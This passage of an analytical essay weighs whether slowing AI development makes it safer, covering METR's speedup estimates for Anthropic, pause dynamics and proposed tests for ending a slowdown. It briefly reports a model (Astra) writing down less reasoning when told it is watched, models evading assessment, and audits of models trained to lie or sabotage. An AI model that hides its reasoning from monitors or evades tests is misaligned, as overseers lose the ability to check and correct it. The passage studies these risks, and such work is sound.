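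The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The polls and METR's estimate are easier to reconcile than they look, because if AI makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

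The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposed a different cause for the speedup after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their speedup might be the same gain arriving a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

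A new training method could raise the rate once and leave it there, whereas AI assistance could keep raising it, because each better model would speed up work on the next. Another year of scores should help to separate the two explanations, since a steady rate would favour nostalgebraist's and a rising rate would favour METR's. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

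Outsiders cannot settle the question sooner because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, said that revealing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious concern for anyone who wants a slower race, though secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR's finding has some credibility because its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

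### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

In July, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

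Dates explain part of the difference from METR's 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the gap between METR's figure and the lower one for Haiku 5.5 to METR's inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Looking only at released models would have missed the latest part of the trend.

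The figures also differ in scope, since Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, while METR's 1.9 covers every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic could then truthfully write that AI had not doubled its pace, and METR could truthfully write that the pace had nearly doubled from all causes.

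That does not fully excuse the August wording. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

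METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same risk in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that the staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

None of these figures measures safety. If AI has doubled the pace of safety research as well as capabilities, the balance between them is unchanged, but no existing index can show whether it has. The evidence that safety is falling behind comes from particular tools, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning. If newer models share Astra's tendency to write down less reasoning when told that someone is reading it, these monitors are becoming less effective as models become more dangerous.

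### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei wants time for operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. According to NDTV Profit, the operational work would fix weaknesses in monitoring, data handling, and the environments where developers train and test agents. Current interpretability methods can only partly explain unexpected behaviour. Better tests would have to work on models that may evade assessment.

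Extra time most predictably helps with operational work, because people already know what a repaired system looks like. Huang also has this kind of work in mind when he calls safety an engineering problem. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its training delay. That is a concrete result, but the company has not explained how serious the issues were or how many it would have fixed without the delay. The number also does not show how many remain.

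Anthropic could estimate how many faults remain in a system by having two teams search it separately. If one team finds 100 faults, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, then the second team found about 40% of all the faults. The system probably has about 200, of which 60 are still hidden. If only 8 appear on both lists, the system probably has about 1,000 faults, and more than 800 are still hidden. The true number is likely to be higher, because the calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find.

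The most encouraging result for alignment is Anthropic's April experiment, in which AI agents far outdid two human researchers. If agents can do such work, a month of delay now allows far more safety research than it would have in 2023. But the agents had a score to improve, and METR's evidence of acceleration has the same limit, since it comes mostly from tasks whose results are easy to check. Researchers have no set of known answers for checking whether a model is deceiving its developers.

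AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because a larger share of capability work can be scored. This would be a good reason to slow down, since people need time to decide what safety research should test and whether to believe the results, and AI speeds up that work least.

People disagree about how much extra time would be enough. Lifland thinks two years would be too few, even allowing for what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI to speed up safety research. If dangerous models would arrive in one year without a slowdown and in three years with one, and researchers have the same chance of solving alignment in any year, the slowdown would make them more likely to solve it in time.

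| Chance of solving alignment each year | Unsolved after one year | Unsolved after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% |

In the first row, two extra years remove three quarters of the danger, which is roughly what Amodei promises. In the second row, they help a little, but superintelligence still most likely arrives before anyone knows how to align it. Amodei and Lifland can therefore agree that time helps but disagree about whether two years are enough. Neither has published an estimate of the yearly chance.

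Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how society should use AI. This does not depend on research succeeding, since legislators can debate a law even while scientists are stuck. But legislators may also do nothing with the time.

### Whether developers would spend it on safety

Anthropic's training delay is an early test of whether extra time makes AI safer, because the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety work. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly 12 person-years of work, a large addition to a field with few specialists.

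However, a company could transfer these people without postponing anything, or postpone a training run and transfer no one. An agreement on pace should therefore include checks on how much staff time and computing power companies put into safety, as well as on the dates. Even these checks would measure effort rather than results. Anthropic has described its effort in some detail but has not yet published a result showing that its next model will be safer than it would have been in November.

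### Whether progress would catch up afterwards

The best-known objection to a pause is that developers would keep buying chips and having ideas while it lasted, then use them all at once when it ended. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. The company preferred AGI to arrive early but gradually, partly because less unused computing power would have accumulated by then.

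The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Suppose that each year a developer's chips double its computing power and its research makes each chip three times as useful, so its effective computing power grows sixfold. The table shows what happens after a one-year pause.

| What stops for a year | Jump when training resumes | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Sixfold | None |
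| Training runs and research | Twofold | About 7 months |
| Training runs, research and chip purchases | None | 12 months |

If a one-year pause stops only training, the developer returns to its old schedule as soon as training resumes, and society gets a year's progress at once. The pause delays only what would have arrived during it. A dangerous ability due three months into the pause would arrive nine months late, but one due a year after the pause would arrive on time.

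Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week postponement is close to the first row. Because research continued, the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in his group's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it keeps the newest model out of research. If companies applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every model from January 2027, Lifland expects that AI research would be fully automated about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would slow the development of new ideas as well as training.

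So the objection is strong against postponed training runs but much weaker against limits on research. It also assumes that a developer will use all of its accumulated advantage in a single training run. A developer with a sixfold advantage could first train a model with twice the effective computing power, study it, and then continue. A developer in a race probably wouldn't do this, so any agreement to pause would also need rules for restarting.

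### Whether safety needs stronger models

Another objection is that people learn to make AI safe by building and using better AI, an idea behind OpenAI's iterative deployment. If this is right, researchers who wait will soon run out of things to learn and will be no better prepared for the next generation's faults.

Amodei's own comparison supports this. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria compared with today's, today's models may look just as primitive by 2029. He would presumably answer that models have since crossed an important line, and that researchers can now study the faults that matter, even if those faults take subtler forms later. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about models nobody has seen.

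The evidence so far is mixed on whether safety methods carry over from one model to another. Anthropic's method for reading features carried over from a tiny model to a commercial one, but its agents' method for supervising stronger models did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Researchers could test this directly by fixing a safety method in advance, applying it unchanged to the next model, and measuring how much of its success remains. If nearly all of the success remains, a long pause to study current models would be useful. If little remains, researchers need to see each new generation, and a short pause after each one would be better than a single pause lasting years.

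Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a decisive level of capability. Amodei's 14-day waiting period, applied to each generation, would give researchers 84 days in all to study them.

### What would end a slowdown

Nobody who wants a slowdown has specified what result would end it. Anthropic will resume pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress. Pachocki wants a milestone in monitoring but has not defined one, and Lifland would wait until people know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous systems safely. Critics can reasonably fear that such a slowdown would never end, or would end whenever the company lost patience.

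The dispute over the factor of two shows that even a numerical criterion can be hard to apply. Anthropic chose the measure, made the estimate and chose the public wording, and months later outside evaluators found that the company might already have crossed the threshold. Lifland thinks contested judgements about when to block a model are unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment. They would at least be easier to check if the developer published the test before knowing the result and someone else ran it.

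In one candidate test, a team trains models to lie, sabotage code or hide a goal, and auditors try to find these planted faults without knowing which models have which. Repeating the test with each generation would show whether auditors are getting better or worse at finding faults as models advance. Auditors who find 60 of 60 planted faults could still be missing about 5% of such faults, and finding 300 of 300 would lower that to about 1%. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, so a good result on this test alone should not end a slowdown.

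Other measurements would cover what planted faults leave out:

- how often agents act without permission, per million tasks, with the same monitoring each time
- how much of a model's misbehaviour its written reasoning reveals
- how well last year's safety methods work on this year's model
- how fast capabilities are growing, with unreleased models included

If the first three improved while the fourth held steady, Amodei would have good evidence that the extra time was helping. If they had not improved after a year of serious effort, his opponents would conclude that slowing down achieves nothing and that developers should return to full speed, while Lifland would conclude that nobody should build the next model. A slowdown agreement would therefore have to specify in advance what happens if the tests show no progress.
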